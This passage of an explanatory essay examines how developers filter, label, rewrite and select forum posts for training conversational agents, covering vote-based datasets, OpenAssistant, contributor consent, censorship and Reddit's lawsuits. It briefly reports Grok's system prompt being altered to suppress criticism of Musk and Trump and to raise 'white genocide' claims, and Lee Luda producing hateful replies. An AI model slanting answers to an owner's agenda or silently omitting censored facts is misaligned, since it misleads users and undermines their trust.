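| Hostile forum, 30% abusive; catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 270,000 | 35,000 | 11% | 4.3% |

In the first case, the filter cuts the proportion of abuse from 2% to 0.2% and keeps 95% of the harmless posts, but nearly three-quarters of what it removes is harmless. Whether the reduction in abuse outweighs the loss of harmless posts depends on how much text the developer can spare and which harmless posts the filter removes. If its mistakes fall mostly on one dialect, the training data could lose much of what that dialect's speakers wrote.

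On the hostile forum, far fewer of the removals are mistakes, but over 4% of what remains is abusive, twice the proportion in the first collection before filtering. This is a reason to use source lists as well as classifiers. A developer could exclude the forum or set a lower threshold there than elsewhere.

The losses from multiple filters also add up. If a developer ran five filters that each wrongly removed 5% of harmless posts, and their mistakes were independent, together they would remove about 23% of the harmless posts. In practice, filters often wrongly remove the same posts, which makes the total loss smaller but concentrates it on certain kinds of writing.

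### Labelling and rewriting

Developers can also label or rewrite the posts that a filter flags instead of deleting them. Baheti and colleagues placed markers before each reply in the training data to show whether their classifiers had rated it offensive or safe, and whether it agreed with the previous comment. The model learned to associate each marker with a kind of reply. After training, the team always gave the model the "safe" and "neutral" markers before it wrote a reply.

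Labelling keeps all 49,000 harmless posts from the example and still gives the model examples of abuse. In this experiment, however, it reduced the proportion of offensive replies only from 26.0% to 22.8%, while training only on safe and neutral replies reduced it to 18.4%. Labelling also hardly changed how often the model agreed with offensive comments. Both versions of DialoGPT had already trained on Reddit without labels for much longer, so labelling might work better if a developer used it from the start.

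A label can also be wrong. If a classifier often marks a dialect as offensive, the model may learn to associate the dialect with abuse and avoid it whenever the developer asks for safe replies, even though the text is still in the training data.

The simplest form of rewriting uses a program to blank out certain details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model for this in April 2026. The model finds personal information such as names and bank account numbers, including in text meant for training. A forum post that ends with the writer's phone number can then stay in the collection without the number.

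A language model can also rewrite the whole post. It might turn the insult in the radiator thread into a suggestion that a beginner should call a plumber. That would be a better reply for an agent to imitate, but nobody on the forum wrote it. Rewriting works best when an abusive post contains something useful, such as a correct repair tip that begins with a sneer. If a developer rewrites a large share of the posts, the agent will learn to talk like the rewriting model, even though the purpose of using posts was to teach it to talk like people.

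*Safety Pretraining* combined filtering with labels and rewriting from the beginning of training, and reported that this produced safer models.

### What developers said in 2025 and 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The leading developers all say in these summaries, and in the documents released with their models, that they filter this data.

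Even a developer with close ties to a social network reports filtering the posts it trains on. SpacexAI (formerly xAI) develops the Grok models and belongs to the same group as X. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists X posts among the pretraining data and says that the company filtered the data "for quality and safety". The company screens for illegal content with keyword rules and classifiers, and it excludes posts by X users who have opted out of training. It may also use people's conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings.

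Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts. On its page about training data, it says that public content from its products helps models to be "contextually aware" and to behave as people expect. But it also removes duplicates and low-quality content, and strips identifying details from some of the data. It also uses labels, which may record a text's topic, sentiment or safety, or how people rated it.

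OpenAI gives slightly more detail about its methods. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company collected text from "community and general-interest sites", among other sources, and filtered it for quality and safety before training. OpenAI may use keyword rules, hashes and classifiers to find illegal content, and it filters training data to reduce personal information. It may also train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, unless users opt out. OpenAI described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, and used the same words for GPT-5.6 in 2026.

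Google uses people's chats with its Gemini apps, with their consent where the law requires it. The *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes safety and quality filters that may remove content such as pornography and violence. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that Google does this filtering case by case.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". In its training summary for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic says it may train on chats if users allow this or send feedback about them. The main websites it lists there are technical, reference, mathematics and document-sharing sites, and it doesn't mention social networks.

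These companies train later models on stored chats, so they have time to check what users wrote. If Tay learned during its conversations, Microsoft could not check users' messages first.

None of the five companies discloses in its summary what thresholds it uses, what share of posts it removes or how often its filters are wrong. They are most specific about illegal content, but insults are usually legal. An outsider can't tell whether any of the companies would have kept the reply that called the tenant stupid.

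The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the summaries, also finds that they lack detail. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The small French developer Pleias receives an A+ for both, and the Swiss AI Initiative receives an A and an A+ for its model Apertus, so companies can disclose much more using the same official template.

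## The case for learning from communities with their own rules

Members of the home-repair forum judged the replies to the tenant before any developer saw them. They gave the explanation 212 votes and the insult −8, and a moderator could have deleted the insult. Some people think developers should start from judgements like these. In their view, communities that vote, moderate and explain their rules have already done most of the curating, and their members have knowledge that a general filter lacks.

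Regulars on a plumbing forum know the subject well enough to tell a correct remedy from a confident mistake, which a blocklist or a toxicity classifier can't do. They also know what manners a situation calls for. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) gives the example of a question about weight loss, which needs different answers in a medical advice forum, a support group and an academic discussion. A developer who applies one threshold to all three will probably be too strict with some or too lax with others.

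### Votes as a filter

The simplest way to use a community's votes is to keep whatever scored well. OpenAI did this in 2019 for WebText, the pretraining data for its model GPT-2. It collected web pages outside Reddit that Reddit users had linked to, and kept a page only if the link had received at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). Three karma is a low threshold, and people may vote for a page because it is funny. The Dolma team later applied the same minimum to Reddit comments.

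Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used votes to choose a much smaller set of examples for post-training. They suspected that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a style. To test this, they trained a model of 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 requests and replies. They took 400 of these from Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer communities that includes Stack Overflow, in the following way:

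1. They divided the communities into a scientific and technical group and a general one, leaving out five niche communities. They drew 200 examples from each group, sampling so that the biggest communities didn't dominate.
2. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone.
3. They took the top answer to each question if it had a score of at least 10.
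4. They discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers.
5. They removed links and images.

Only the second and third steps use votes. The explanation in the radiator thread would fail the fourth step because it is only 640 characters long. An answer that began "I had the same problem last winter" would also fail it, although people often talk that way. The developers relied on the community to find good answers but imposed their own idea of how an agent should sound.

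"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones. Its Reddit training data is therefore 150 stories and poems chosen by hand from the most popular posts on r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to a premise. The paper takes only questions from r/AskReddit and uses them for testing, because the top answers weren't reliable.

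The finished model did well for its time. Crowd workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and it tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. To test how much the selection mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either filtered or unfiltered, and had ChatGPT grade their answers from 1 to 6. Filtering raised the average grade by half a point. Because the filters selected answers by votes, length and style together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the votes.

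The 1,000 examples included no conversations, and in six out of ten test conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The team then added 30 dialogues, 20 of them adapted from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Ten conversations are a small test, and the team had edited the threads to sound like an assistant. Still, the result suggests that a model may need very few examples to learn to hold a conversation.

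Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used votes less directly, to choose examples of good text for training a quality classifier. They took threads from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, and kept only those with at least three comments, a question score of at least 0, and a best-answer score of at least 5. They then joined each question to its top answer, choosing the longest if several tied.

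These threads made up about half of the 200,000 good examples. The rest came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of requests and replies that *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as synthetic. The classifier learned which words and pairs of neighbouring words distinguished the good examples from 200,000 random web pages. The team then used it to score a large collection of web pages and kept the top 10%.

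If the radiator thread had appeared on that subreddit, it would have qualified easily. The classifier would have learned from the question and the explanation, but not from the insult, the joke or the fuller answer.

Li and colleagues compared sets of good examples by training a model of about seven billion parameters on the pages selected using each set. They averaged the results of 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

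| Good examples shown to the classifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| r/ExplainLikeImFive and OpenHermes 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText | 34.7 |

Popular explanations, combined with synthetic replies, were better examples for filtering than an encyclopaedia. But OpenWebText2, which also relies on Reddit users' votes, did worst. What people were voting for seems to matter, since an upvote for an explanation is probably better evidence of good writing than an upvote for a link. The tests mostly cover knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show which examples would produce the best conversation.

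Two other results count against simply trusting communities. Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. They also found that replacing a third of their filtered web text with sources many developers consider good, including Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, lowered a smaller model's average score from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same sources improved three less carefully filtered collections.

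Developers have continued to use this approach. Li and colleagues name the Olmo 2 models and the Nemotron-CC dataset among later projects that built on their benchmark or curation methods. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset whose developers used the same classifier alongside one of their own. The method also produced DCLM-Baseline, the strictest of the filters that Mohri and colleagues compared with unfiltered text. Through the classifier, voters on a single subreddit have influenced which pages across the web a model learns from. Any bias in their taste also affects that selection, including a bias against writing that doesn't resemble an explanation.

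### Preferences from votes and times

Votes can also supply preference data, but raw vote counts rank the joke in the radiator thread above the fuller answer, which was posted late, after most readers had probably left.

Researchers at Stanford dealt with this problem by looking at when people posted their replies. According to Hugging Face's description of the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, the dataset records a reply as preferred if it was posted later than another and still has a higher score. If the earlier reply has the higher score, the researchers draw no conclusion, because it had longer to collect votes.

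A simple model shows why the order matters. Suppose that a reply's score s is its appeal a multiplied by its exposure e, the number of readers who saw it. Then

a = s / e

If reply A came later than reply B, fewer readers saw it, so if A still has a higher score, it must have greater appeal. But if A came first, its higher score could be due to greater appeal or just greater exposure. For example, a reply with 40 votes after ten hours has earned 4 an hour, while a later one with 30 votes after two hours has earned 15 an hour, so readers may well have liked the later one better.

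The radiator thread shows what the rule does in practice, with some invented posting times.

| Reply | Posted after the question | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 5 minutes | 41 |
| Explanation | 40 minutes | 212 |
| Insult | 1 hour | −8 |
| Fuller answer | 2 days | 2 |

The four replies make six pairs. The researchers required both replies to have a score of at least 2, which rules out the three pairs that contain the insult. The explanation came after the joke and has more votes, so the dataset would record it as preferred. The fuller answer came last and has the fewest votes of the remaining three, so it can't be compared with either of the others. This leaves one pair, which is correct. Under this rule, a model no longer learns that the joke is better than the fuller answer, but it doesn't learn that the fuller answer is better either.

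The rule corrects for when replies were posted, but it doesn't correct for readers' taste. If the joke had been posted after the explanation and still scored higher, the dataset would have recorded the joke as the better reply. A comment's score also affects its exposure. Readers can see the score, and a high one attracts more votes, so a late reply that gets a few quick upvotes may keep rising for that reason.

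The researchers reduced some of these problems by choosing their sources carefully. They picked 18 subreddits, each with at least 100,000 subscribers, where people ask questions and value replies for being helpful. They left out edited posts and comments by moderators or the person who asked the question. They ended up with 385,563 pairs on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that one comparison by paid workers costs about $1.30. At that price, a collection of this size would cost around $500,000.

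A model trained to predict the preferred reply was right for 72.8% of pairs it had not seen. According to the description on Hugging Face, such predictions are poor when the subreddits are unrelated, for instance when a model trained on cooking replies judges advice about cars. This fits the idea that each community has its own standards, though the model may just have learned too little about cars. The researchers also warn that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, English-speaking countries.

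Researchers still train on this dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses its pairs from four subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. But in a recent comparison, Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on the dataset, first on the preferred replies and then on the pairs, and all three got worse. Another language model judged the models' answers by comparing them with reference replies written by an AI assistant. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of assistant replies that annotators had compared under explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the amount of data grew.

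Banerjee and colleagues suggest three likely causes. Votes reflect visibility, humour and local norms as well as helpfulness. The replies are forum comments, so the models learned a style that the judge didn't reward. The trained models also varied a lot in answer length, which suggests the examples were inconsistent. Limiting the topics and filtering by score didn't solve the problem.

The comparison is a serious warning for anyone who wants to build a conventional assistant from forum votes. It is weaker evidence of whether the dataset could help an agent talk as people do, because the judge compared every answer with an assistant's reply. A developer could also use the pairs only to choose between replies, without first training the model to imitate them.

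### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have too few votes for a dataset like this, or discuss subjects so sensitive that asking members to rank replies could hurt them. Gerard and Volkova propose learning from what members accept: the posts that moderators leave up and that people answer, share or vote for. They call their method density-guided response optimization, and it works as follows:

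1. A sentence encoder, which is a separate model from the agent, turns each accepted reply and the message it answered into a list of numbers. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, where texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. For a new message, a program finds the most similar earlier messages (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies that the community accepted there.
3. For each possible new reply, the program measures how densely these accepted replies surround it.
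4. When it compares two possible replies, the program treats the one in the denser area as preferred.
5. The developer trains the agent on these pairs, just as if people had labelled them.

The program estimates density by adding up the influence of the accepted replies, which fades with distance. With the usual formula for this, the density at a reply's position x is

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−d_j² / 2σ²)

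where k is the number of accepted replies, d_j is the distance from x to accepted reply j, and σ controls how quickly the influence fades. Suppose that σ is 1 and that there are three accepted replies about cold radiators. A new reply at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them has a density of about 0.79. Another at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has a density of about 0.09, so the program prefers the first.

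This could help with the fuller answer. It recommends the same remedy as the popular explanation, so the two would probably be close together on the map, and the fuller answer would score well despite having only two votes. But a correct but unusual remedy might score badly because few accepted replies resemble it.

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset. They put all the training replies on the map without using any data on which ones people had preferred. Then they took new pairs of replies and counted how often the one in the denser area was the one recorded as preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The table also gives results for a model trained on the recorded preferences.

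| Subreddit | Density | Model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

Density did better than guessing in every community and came close to the trained model in some. It was usually more accurate when the gap in votes was wide. When the program ignored the message and measured density among replies to all kinds of questions, instead of locally, accuracy fell in every subreddit, and in three of them it was within three percentage points of guessing.

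The test covers only part of the argument because it doesn't measure how well density separates accepted replies from those that moderators delete. Every reply in the Stanford dataset has a score of at least 2, so the program was choosing between two replies that the community had tolerated.

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to communities with no preference labels. They used posts from eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and from Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document a conflict. Three language models judged which of two agents gave the more relevant and authentic reply. On a sample of 200 examples, their combined verdict matched the majority view of three human experts 78% of the time.

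The judges preferred the new method to the original model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the community. They preferred it much less often to a model simply trained on the community's posts, in 53.8% of comparisons for the Reddit groups and 57.6% for the forums, with the other two communities in between. (The paper's text gives 58.8% for Reddit, but its results table gives 53.8%.) Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the community's own text, and density adds a little more.

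The method has risks, which Gerard and Volkova describe at length. It copies whatever a community accepts, including harmful norms and misinformation. In an eating-disorder group where members praised each other for skipping meals, the agent would learn to praise them too. The posts mainly reflect active members and moderators, and omit people who only read or have left. A coordinated group could also change what the agent learns by flooding a forum with posts and votes.

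The density scores can also be meaningless when no candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one example, the context was a discussion of whether pharmacies could safely supply their own version of a weight-loss drug. The program had to choose between two irrelevant candidates, a question about a shortage and a definition of the keto diet. It chose the definition, and training would still have treated this choice as a real preference.

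For these reasons, Gerard and Volkova recommend the method only for stable, sufficiently large communities whose values match the agent's purpose, and not for a whole platform. They think that without the community's consent, oversight and a way to complain, researchers should use it to study norms, not to build agents for release. Developers outside the community still have to decide which communities qualify.

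### Conversations written for the purpose

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking a community to write the training data. LAION's volunteer project OpenAssistant is the best-known attempt. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project's volunteers produced 161,443 messages, about 8,600 of them synthetic.

The volunteers built conversation trees. Each tree starts with one opening message and branches whenever people write different replies to the same message, so any path from the opening to a later message is a possible conversation. The work had five steps:

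1. A volunteer wrote an opening message. This was so popular that a lottery decided which openings to continue.
2. Other volunteers checked the opening for spam, rule-breaking and quality.
3. Volunteers added replies, playing either the user or the assistant.
4. Others checked the replies in the same way.
5. Volunteers ranked competing assistant replies to the same message.

The project's guidelines told people playing the assistant to be polite and concise, check their facts and warn users about dangerous activities. Those playing the user were supposed to ask varied questions that reflected real needs. Volunteers who ranked replies had to put accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore their own beliefs. These rankers at least had written instructions about what to reward, whereas an upvote on an ordinary forum can mean that a reply was true, funny or familiar.

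Volunteers still disagreed, so the project combined their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method accepts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would contradict those it has already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two prefer A to B. These preferences don't conflict, so the final order is A, B, C. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the method would drop the preference with the weakest majority.

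Moderation was partly automatic. The system removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam, and human moderators reviewed those flagged for hate speech, sexual content or personal information. Volunteers earned points for good contributions and lost them for bad ones. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which listed the people whose messages received the most complaints. They banned volunteers they caught pasting replies from ChatGPT.

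Kilcher and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to compare 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that had stayed. The deleted messages had higher scores, but these were still low, with an average of 1.97% for obscenity, compared with 0.57% for the others. Most deleted messages were therefore probably not abusive. Some may have been inaccurate or badly written, and others disappeared because they replied to a deleted message. This supports the claim that a community catches problems that a toxicity classifier misses.

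The full collection has 66,497 trees, but most contain only an opening message. Volunteers finished 10,968, with about eight messages each. In a chat ranking that used language models as judges, a Falcon model trained only on the top-ranked conversations scored 1192, ahead of ChatGPT at 1110. It did much worse than ChatGPT on other tests, scoring 0.09 to ChatGPT's 0.72 in programming. Some users told the team that the project's models sounded less robotic than commercial ones, though nobody measured this.

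Training on the rankings helped less than the team had hoped. It improved some results but not others, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people rather than by the model being trained. The Stanford dataset has the same limitation.

The main objection to the project is that a small group of similar people set the tone. Ziems and colleagues' description of the volunteers as young and mostly male comes from a survey that the team announced on Discord, a chat platform. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and active members were more likely to see the survey, so we can't use it to determine who the volunteers were as a whole.

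It may be a better guide to who wrote the data, because a few very active people contributed much of it. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these people's values and interests are probably over-represented. Each message needed reviews from only a few volunteers, so people with similar tastes could easily have approved each other's work. Most of the messages were in English or Spanish. Spanish was common because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the project.

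Supporters can answer that every source of judgements has this problem. Paid annotators are often few, and companies rarely reveal who they are or what instructions they receive. OpenAssistant published its guidelines, messages and rankings, so anyone can look for bias and correct some of it. Kilcher and colleagues suggest assigning topics from random Wikipedia pages, which would make the subjects more varied but wouldn't change who writes about them. A developer could also limit how many messages to use from each person, though this would discard work by the most committed volunteers.

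## The case for giving contributors a say in selection

A developer who trains on everything, filters out abuse or relies on a forum's votes still decides alone whose words to use. Some people object that no way of selecting text is neutral, so the people whose writing the developer uses or leaves out should share in the decision.

Nobody asked the tenant or the people who replied whether their posts could be used for training. The tenant might be glad to help train an agent, or might not want a company to profit from the post. The writer of the fuller answer might be annoyed to learn that a filter removed it for being one vote short. Even the person who called the tenant stupid might give permission. A writer's consent is therefore little evidence that a text is good for training, and developers would still need another way to judge quality.

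Supporters also disagree about how much say contributors should have. Some would be satisfied if developers published what they used. Others want developers to ask permission first, or to let contributors help write the rules for what stays in the training data.

### From documentation to participation

The case for giving contributors a say draws heavily on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a collection of web text doesn't represent humanity just because it is huge. Some people have no internet access or rarely post, and others leave platforms where users harass them. Crawlers then miss some sites, and filters remove more text. At each step, people with dominant views are more likely to stay in the data. One of their examples was GPT-2, whose developers chose pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey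 had found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to choose text deliberately, instead of taking whatever was available, and to document what they chose and why. They also wanted developers to budget for this work from the start and collect no more than they could document. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 17,000 years to read the three trillion tokens in Dolma, so in practice documentation at this scale has to describe sources and samples.

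Some researchers have recommended working with the people a model would affect, including those who would never use it, but they didn't propose giving contributors a vote or a veto. Supporters of giving contributors a say in selection go further, partly because contributors supplied the material and partly because they understand it. For example, a forum's regulars know whether "you muppet" is an insult or a greeting there.

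The lack of a neutral selection doesn't by itself mean that contributors should choose, since their choices wouldn't be neutral either. Accountability is a stronger argument. If every selection favours some people over others, whoever makes it should have to answer to those it affects. To hold a developer to account, people first need to know that it has used their words. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions "community and general-interest sites", which wouldn't tell the tenant whether the radiator thread was included.

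### When a censor does the filtering

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that censors can use the same methods that developers use to make models safe. A blocklist can contain the names of dissidents instead of obscenities, and a classifier can recognise a kind of opinion instead of a kind of abuse, so the effect of these methods depends on who defines the unwanted text.

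Their main example is China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". Citing the Financial Times, they describe how Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building a set of keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has also been developing a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training.

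Censorship in one country can also affect developers elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese. Their developers may not have intended this, but the Chinese government had heavily influenced the text available for training. This is also a problem for supporters of open text, because a developer who uses Chinese web pages unfiltered still inherits the government's selection.

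Filtering before pretraining is an expensive way to control a model, because the censor has to train it again from the start. Ball and Hackemann point out that it also has the deepest effect. A model can't produce information that was missing from its pretraining unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in the conversation. Users may also find such gaps hard to detect, because an agent that has never learned about an event won't openly refuse to discuss it.

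None of this makes ordinary filtering censorship. Ball and Hackemann say that safety work is necessary and should continue. They reserve the word "misuse" for filtering that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions. The second category is broad, and a critic could say that it covers much commercial curation, since companies seldom disclose what their filters remove.

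They recommend competition between models, better auditing, public education and more reflection by researchers. They don't call for contributors to have a say, and it isn't clear that giving them one would help in the hardest cases they discuss, because a government that can dictate what goes into a corpus can also appoint the people who review it. Contributors are more likely to have influence where a developer is free to listen to them and outsiders can check whether it does.

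### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

Private owners can also decide what a model should learn. In June 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in gaps and removing mistakes, and then retrain Grok on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts", meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

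Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* reports that Musk justified his plan by saying that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". He had also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. Anyone who filters training data judges some text to be garbage, and the developers of Olmo 3 also had a language model rewrite Reddit posts. But they were turning posts into exam questions, whereas Musk proposed to correct what people had written about the world, including on subjects where people disagree about what the errors are.

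Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that other companies were already having such conversations and that Musk had only said so openly. She warned that a few companies control AI models and that their incentives may differ from their users'. She suggested treating powerful models more like utilities. The Decoder concluded that Grok was moving further towards amplifying political opinions under its owner's influence.

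The plan is also circular, because Grok would correct the text its successor learned from. Suppose Grok treated a false claim about vaccines as true. Ordinary web text would contain both the claim and people disputing it. If Grok "corrected" every document first, the text would contain only the claim, and its successor would be even less likely to reject it.

Musk's appeal for facts was open to the public, but the replies came from whichever X users saw the post and felt like answering. Their suggestions included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories, and xAI would decide which ones to use. A serious attempt to consult contributors would need a better way of choosing participants and a promise about what would happen to their suggestions.

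It is unclear how much of the plan xAI carried out. In the best-documented cases from before the announcement, people changed Grok's instructions, which is far easier than changing its training data. In February 2025, an xAI employee edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation, so that Grok would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The company said the change was unauthorised and reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. Ball and Hackemann instead describe a deliberate effort to promote Musk's political agenda. They note that Grok's tone shifted quickly after Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked. xAI probably didn't make such quick changes by rewriting a corpus and training a new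 model on it.

In July 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI was being much more selective about the training data for its next model. That October, the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Grok writes. Neither shows that xAI rewrote all its training data. In its summary for Grok 4.5, xAI mentions filtering "for quality and safety", which could cover anything from deleting spam to deleting opinions the company's owner considers mistaken.

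### Lee Luda and the meaning of consent

Asking contributors for permission gives them more direct control. A 2021 case in South Korea shows how little a company might count as permission and what limit one regulator set.

The South Korean start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. Users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and ScatterLab suspended the service after 20 days. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission then investigated where the chatbot's language had come from.

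Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes how ScatterLab built its chatbot Lee Luda from private chats, which it had collected from the popular Korean messaging service KakaoTalk through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to train its algorithms, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so a user could receive the exact words a stranger had written to a friend or partner.

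ScatterLab relied on terms mentioning "New Service Development", which people accepted when they logged into the two apps. The commission decided that this was not explicit consent, because people could not have anticipated from those words that the company would use their messages to build a chatbot. ScatterLab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. The commission also found that the company had published 1,431 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations on the code-sharing site GitHub.

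The commission found eight violations and fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used. The commission's chairman said that even experts had disagreed about the case, but that it made clear that companies must inform people and get their explicit consent.

ScatterLab relaunched the chatbot on its own platform in October 2022. Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, reports the company's account of the changes. The new version generated its replies instead of choosing sentences that people had written, and the company had pseudonymised its training data by replacing details that identify someone. The company also introduced a system to detect and penalise abusive users. In a random sample, the company judged 99.56% of the chatbot's replies to be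 safe, against a target of 99%.

These measures make it less likely that someone will recognise a friend's words in a reply, but they don't require the friend's permission. Each chat also had at least two authors, and the person at the other end may never have used either app. If every author had to agree, a developer could use far fewer private chats.

The commission's reasoning doesn't apply directly to forums, because people who post in public expect strangers to read what they write. But its question about what people could have anticipated is still useful. Someone who answered a plumbing question in 2012 could hardly have expected the answer to train a conversational agent. People who post today have probably heard that this happens and may have accepted terms that disclose it, though few users of a large platform can negotiate those terms.

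### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit's users own their posts but give the company a licence to distribute them. Google, OpenAI and other companies pay Reddit for permission to train on the posts. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Reddit said these agreements let it enforce protections for its users, including "the right to delete your content". According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, licensees have to use an interface that notifies them when a user deletes a post or comment.

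Reddit has sued companies that it alleges took the posts without such an agreement. In the first suit, filed against Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, Reddit alleges that the company used automated programs, or bots, to copy its content to train Claude. It also alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

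Reddit is suing Anthropic under state law for breach of contract, unfair competition and similar wrongs, not for copyright infringement. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* said copyright claims would be harder to prove. Anthropic argued that the case was really about copyright and moved it to federal court, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back on March 30, 2026. She wrote that Reddit's claims arose from violations of its terms and, among other things, from "interference with privacy covenants owed to users". According to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), she concluded that one of the claims was meant to enforce privacy rights that users themselves held under their contract with Reddit.

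Thompson also wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic. But she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and her statements rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the suit, again on copyright grounds. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that the two sides argued for nearly two hours before Judge Harold Kahn on August 12. The judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule, according to Miller (2026) in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*.

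Reddit filed the second suit in October 2025, in a federal court in Manhattan, against Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and three scraping companies, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots, to copy excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity uses the excerpts to answer questions. Perplexity has replied that it doesn't train foundation models and only summarises and cites Reddit discussions, according to Built In's *Reddit Isn’t Just Suing Perplexity — It’s Challenging AI’s Entire Business Model*. This suit is therefore mainly about what an agent may look up, but it could also affect how developers collect training data.

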